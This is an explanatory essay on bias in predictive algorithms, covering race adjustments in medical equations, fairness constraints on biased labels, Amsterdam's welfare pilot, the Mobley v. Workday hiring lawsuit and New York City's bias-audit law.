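The researchers attribute much of the difference to underreported family history, but that alone seems too small to explain it. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants also had an affected relative and only 5.9% reported one. The unreported cases would make up less than 3% of the people with no recorded family history, and the odds ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.7. Wrong reports, unequal screening or chance must also have contributed. The new model also gained a general adjustment for race along with the one for family history,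 so the rise to 74.4% doesn't measure the effect of poor records alone. The model with race predicted better, whatever the reason.

Race adjustments can also do harm. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes how a race adjustment in the standard estimate of kidney function led to fewer Black patients being diagnosed with kidney disease or referred to specialists.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from equations for kidney function, lung function and heart disease risk. Two other societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they thought the loss of accuracy from removing it would be unfair to underserved patients.

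Removing race doesn't make an equation free of assumptions about it. Lung tests compare a patient's breath with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height should manage. Black Americans have lower average readings than White Americans, and some of that gap may come from pollution, dangerous work and other harmful exposures. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how far the new equation without race moves the expected reading for Black patients towards the one for White patients:

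implied share due to exposure = (new value − old Black value) / (old White value − old Black value)

If the old equations predicted 2.5 liters for a Black patient and 3.0 for a similar White patient, and the new one predicts 2.81 for both, the Black patient's predicted value rises by 0.31 liters, or 62% of the 0.5-liter gap. The researchers found the same average share for Black adults in a US health survey. Using the new equation is therefore equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap, although nobody intended that assumption.

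The right choice also depends on the use. In 1978, US workplace rules required a race adjustment for cotton workers' lung tests so that employers would not reject Black applicants for having lower readings. In a clinic, the same adjustment can make a damaged lung look normal. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) suggests finding the individual characteristics that race stands in for and using those, instead of keeping race or simply dropping it.

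### When fairness constraints correct a faulty label

A fairness constraint is a condition that a model has to meet during training, such as having the same true positive rate in every group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that the right constraint can make a model more accurate when the labels are biased, although people often assume that constraints reduce accuracy.

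Suppose groups A and B each have 200 job applicants, 100 of whom are qualified. The best possible rule accepts 80 of the qualified applicants and 20 of the unqualified ones in each group. But past managers randomly marked half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| … whom the best rule accepts | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
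| Unqualified | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| … whom the best rule accepts | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 60 (40%) |

Without a constraint, a model trained on these files would reject everyone in group B. Of the 100 people in that group whom the best rule accepts, only 40 are recorded as qualified, so rejecting all 100 appears to reduce errors.

If the model must now have equal true positive rates in both groups, the best rule still qualifies, because random mislabeling leaves its 80% true positive rate unchanged. Rejecting all of group B would now mean rejecting all of group A too, which adds 60 errors in group A and removes only 20 in group B. The best rule therefore has the fewest errors against the recorded labels, even with those labels uncorrected.

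Let r be group B's share of the applicants, η the best rule's error rate, and ν the share of group B's qualified people with the wrong label. If mislabeling is the only fault, the constraint recovers the best rule when:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.5, which gives 0.2. The condition can fail if group B is large or the best rule makes many errors, because the correct labels in group A then have too little influence. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that in this setting the constraint works exactly when Blum and Stangl's conditions hold. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule's error rate differs from person to person.

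The choice of constraint matters because it can exclude the best rule. If the designer also requires equal false positive rates, the best rule fails, because it appears to accept 40% of unqualified people in group B and only 20% in group A (last row of the table).

The proof assumes that both groups really have the same share of qualified people and that mislabeling affects qualified people in group B at random. If managers mainly marked down mothers, for example, the 80% would no longer hold. Blum and Stangl argue that equal rates are plausible in some settings, such as when different groups commit a crime about equally often but police arrest them for it at very different rates.

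Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, also works in their model if the only fault is mislabeling. It can fail if some records are missing as well. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified people. Managers label half of the qualified people as unqualified, and 200 of the unqualified people never enter the files. The files then list 50 of 200 people as qualified, or 25%, which is the true rate, so reweighting changes nothing and the wrong labels remain. Amsterdam's training data may have had both faults, since it covered only people under investigation and relied on subjective labels.

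Amsterdam's choice of measure could also have hidden a problem. Suppose two groups of 200 applicants each include 100 who did nothing wrong, and a model wrongly flags 20 of those 100 in each group. If past investigators wrongly recorded half of group B's blameless people as worth investigating, the files would show only 10 wrongful flags among 50 blameless people. The measured false positive rate would still be 20%, but wrongful flags as a share of the whole group would fall from 10% to 5%. Equalizing that share, as the city did, would allow the model to flag more innocent people in group B.

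### When constraints only move errors

Many institutions buy their models and can adjust only the output scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of adjusting scores, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Their model predicted which students would succeed, so that advisors could contact the others. They used their own model but treated it as a vendor's product they could not change.

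Before the researchers applied any of the six methods, the calibrated model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Two of the methods widened this gap. Both, as implemented, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, and international students were the smaller group. With one of these methods, the share of struggling international students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and advisors would not have known to contact those students.

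Another method brought the groups' predicted success rates close together, but only by flagging about half of all students, more than the 8% to 25% the college's advisors could handle. A fourth method changed almost nothing.

When McConvey and colleagues set one of the failed methods to favor the group with the worse predictions instead of the smaller group, the gap between domestic and international students narrowed, but errors still moved from some students to others. The study covers one college and doesn't identify what caused the original disparities. Not identifying the cause is also the methods' weakness, since they adjust scores the same way whether a gap comes from bad labels, a poor model or real differences in how students are doing.

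### When the remedy lies outside the model

Some disparities need a fix that no model can provide. The cancer score that includes race could put more Black patients on a screening list, but they would still need to get an appointment. *Differences in Colorectal Cancer Outcomes by Race and Insurance* reports that much of the difference in survival between Black and White patients probably comes from barriers to timely, high-quality care. Relabeling the care management score helped it find sick Black patients but did not remove the barriers that had kept spending on them low.

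Adjusting arrest records can't recover crimes that nobody detected. A police department could instead assign some patrols at random, which would give it comparable records from every district and keep its forecasts from determining where it looks for crime.

An employer that attracts few female applicants can debias its screening model and still hire few women. It may need to advertise elsewhere or change whom it interviews. Blum and Stangl mention the Rooney Rule, which began in American football and requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In a mathematical model of biased hiring, a similar rule increased both the quality of hires and the share from the minority group.

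*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) found many papers on biased datasets but fewer on how to fix the process that collects the data.

The usual reply is that a model can be repaired sooner than an institution. The manufacturer of the care management software removed most of its measured bias by changing the label, while unequal access to care has lasted for generations. Waiting for hospitals to become fair before correcting the score would have left sick patients without help that was already available. This reply is strongest when the fault is in the score and independent evidence shows that the repair works. Amsterdam's repair was also quick, but the city had much weaker evidence of what was wrong.

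Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, thought the city was solving the wrong problem. He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, objected that people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. When the city ended the pilot, it returned all screening to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

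## Who holds the evidence and who has to act

Amsterdam controlled its records, its model and its caseworkers' decisions, so it could test or change any of them. An employer that buys a hiring screener usually holds only part of the evidence, and the vendor holds much of the rest.

| Test | What it needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the disparity | Final decisions and each person's group | Institution, if people disclosed their group |
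| Swap the label | The label's definition, the inputs, a second outcome for the same people, and a way to retrain | Vendor has the definition and training code; institution has the outcomes |
| Check the records | A remeasured sample or an outside survey | Institution or an outside body |
| Retrain the model | Training data, code and settings | Vendor |
| Paired-resume audit | Permission to run test applications through the tool | Vendor or institution |
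| Equal-score and full-adherence tests | Scores, recommended actions, final decisions and group | Vendor often stores the scores; institution makes the decisions |
| Vary the threshold | Everyone's score and the threshold in use | Split in the same way |

Even researchers who have a data agreement with the vendor may lack some of the evidence. Those who studied pymetrics, for example, did not have the employers' final decisions. People who suspect that a tool has harmed them usually start with much less.

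### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm blog Law and the Workplace (2024), one gap was that he had not said whether the software screened people by the employers' criteria, by Workday's own algorithm or by both. This is another form of the question of whether bias is inherited or introduced, and an applicant who sees only a rejection email has little chance of answering it.

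Mobley amended the complaint, and Lin let part of it proceed in July 2024. Federal job discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company is not an agent when an employer uses its program to sort people by birth date and drop everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part in decisions about applicants.

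Lin also worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and employers used it unknowingly, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be. She dismissed the claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate but kept the disparate impact claims, which do not require intent.

At that stage a judge has to take the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence that the software is biased. Lin found it plausible that the algorithm caused the rejections, given how many there were, that some came in the middle of the night, and that Mobley alleged biased training data. She also noted his references to research on biased algorithms and to Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. But a 1:50 a.m. email shows at most that a computer rejected him, and the computer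 could have been applying a simple rule chosen by the employer, such as a minimum number of years in a similar job.

### The age claims

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. The collective covers applications since September 24, 2020. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) includes applicants whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, if the result was not a recommendation to hire and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

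The definition excludes anyone screened only by criteria the employer had chosen. To decide who it covers, someone has to find out which feature handled each application, and applicants can't see that information.

Workday objected that one disputed feature, which Mobley says learns from a company's current staff, would affect applicants differently at each employer. It also said in court that this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI products. Mobley's complaint names pymetrics as one source of the assessments. Lin deferred the question of how far any disparity was "driven by employer preferences rather than Workday's own algorithms".

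She also reasoned that a common policy can have a provable net effect even if some employers show no disparity. A net effect may be enough to let a group sue together, but it is weak evidence of what caused the disparity. Pooling data across jobs can hide gaps at particular jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. It can also create an overall gap if older people apply more often for jobs that reject nearly everybody. Separating these possibilities requires scores and decisions for each job.

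### The discovery order of May 29, 2026

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give the company legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning them did not waive it. Lin let the ruling stand in June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers.

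The applicant data sits on Workday's systems, but the contracts say it belongs to Workday's customers. The contracts let Workday disclose the data under a court order, and Lin cited that exception when she found that Workday could probably get enough data to notify applicants. A year later, Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday a right to obtain the data whenever it wanted, so the plaintiffs couldn't demand it from Workday. Yet some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

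The plaintiffs had also lost time. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (January 2026), Lin noted that they had received a customer list in October 2025 and had still not subpoenaed anyone on it.

Beeler ordered Workday to hand over federal employment reports about its workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports may help show what Workday knew. They are a poor substitute for applicant data, since the standard report, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex but not by age.

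Workday could break the deadlock by running agreed calculations on the stored data and returning only totals, much as Amsterdam did for journalists. The plaintiffs have said they don't need applicants' names. Totals by job, score and age group would be enough for an equal-score test if the employers supplied their final decisions. The plaintiffs would still need Workday's help to find out whether a different model would have narrowed the gap.

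### Where the case stood in December 2026

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's job discrimination law to continue. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected this argument because under California law a vendor answers directly for its own part in hiring. She also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the tools on its own applicants. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

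More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10 Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up into individual cases and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

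### Why inheritance is not a complete defense

A disparate-impact case has three steps, which Manasturean, in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, traces to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*:

1. The claimant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
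3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for transfers to better jobs, which kept out most of its Black employees. Much of that disparity came from segregated schools, which the company did not run. The company still lost in court because it had not shown that the requirements were related to doing the jobs well.

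"Cause" therefore has a narrower meaning in the first step than in most of the tests described so far. The claimant has to show that using the screener produces the disparity, but not how the screener came to do so.

Suppose a screener recommends 60% of men and 40% of women, and the best possible model fitted to the same records would recommend 60% of men and 48% of women. By the definitions used here, 12 points of the gap are inherited and 8 are introduced. All 20 points count in the first step. In the second step, the employer has to defend the label. If the model predicts supervisors' ratings, and supervisors marked women down, accurate predictions of those ratings don't prove that the screener finds good workers. In the third step, the better-fitting model is one possible alternative, and a model trained on a fairer label might be another.

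Inheritance can still help the employer, whose defense may succeed if the label is a sound measure of the work and every good model leaves a similar gap. An age disparity is also easier to defend, because federal law lets the employer rely on a reasonable factor other than age, and a less discriminatory alternative doesn't automatically defeat that defense.

### The 2025 executive order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. Lin approved the Workday age collective less than a month after the order.

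The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. But even before the order, it had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The larger loss may be in investigations, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a private claimant has to survive a motion to dismiss first, perhaps with only rejection emails as evidence.

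### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

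The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can do badly in an audit and remain in use. It also doesn't require figures for age or disability, so an employer could publish a complete audit of a tool like Workday's with no figures relevant to the age collective.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but the city has rarely found violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that enforcement was ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

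Stronger enforcement would produce more reports, but they still wouldn't show what caused a disparity. Three tools could each recommend 60% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75, for different reasons. One accurately predicts ratings from supervisors who marked women down. Another has sound ratings to learn from, but its developer trained it badly. The third has a gap only near the threshold the employer picked. Their selection-rate tables would be identical, but the first employer would need a new label to train on, the second would need its vendor to retrain the model, and the third could move the threshold.

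Comparing groups at the median can also miss disparities in who is selected. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the share of women in the top half may be a poor guide to the share of women it interviews. A more useful report would name the label, give the group difference in that label, and show the impact ratio at several thresholds, including the one in use.

### Vendors and employers blame each other

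Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. It says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, and that each decides which features to turn on and how to set them up. Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data. This is a serious argument about evidence as well as blame, because there may be no single fault to find.

Employers that buy a finished product can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so they may not be able to see a fault the vendor introduced. That is a good reason to hold vendors responsible for their models, but it doesn't excuse an employer that never checks whom the tool rejects. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that outsourcing a hiring function to a vendor may not transfer the legal risk. According to Mills, Connecticut has gone further and since October 2026 has barred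 employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

Lawyers are giving employers and vendors conflicting advice about bias testing. Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, tells them to ask vendors for documents showing how they test for bias. Favro, in *AI Governance*, tells companies that want to keep such tests privileged to restrict them to lawyers and the technical experts working under those lawyers. A vendor that does this will have little to show an employer that asks for its documents.

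Privilege also constrains the vendor. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that cites favorable test results in its court defense risks having to disclose the data behind them. The firm suggests separating tests done for legal advice from tests done for regulatory compliance, which would let vendors share the compliance tests.

If its contract gives it access to the scores, an employer can compare them on its own with its final decisions, job by job, and try other thresholds. If the gap is already in the scores, it can check the label against how well the people it hired later performed, though it will have no such records for the people it turned away. Retraining the model would still require the vendor, so the time to negotiate for that is before signing the contract.
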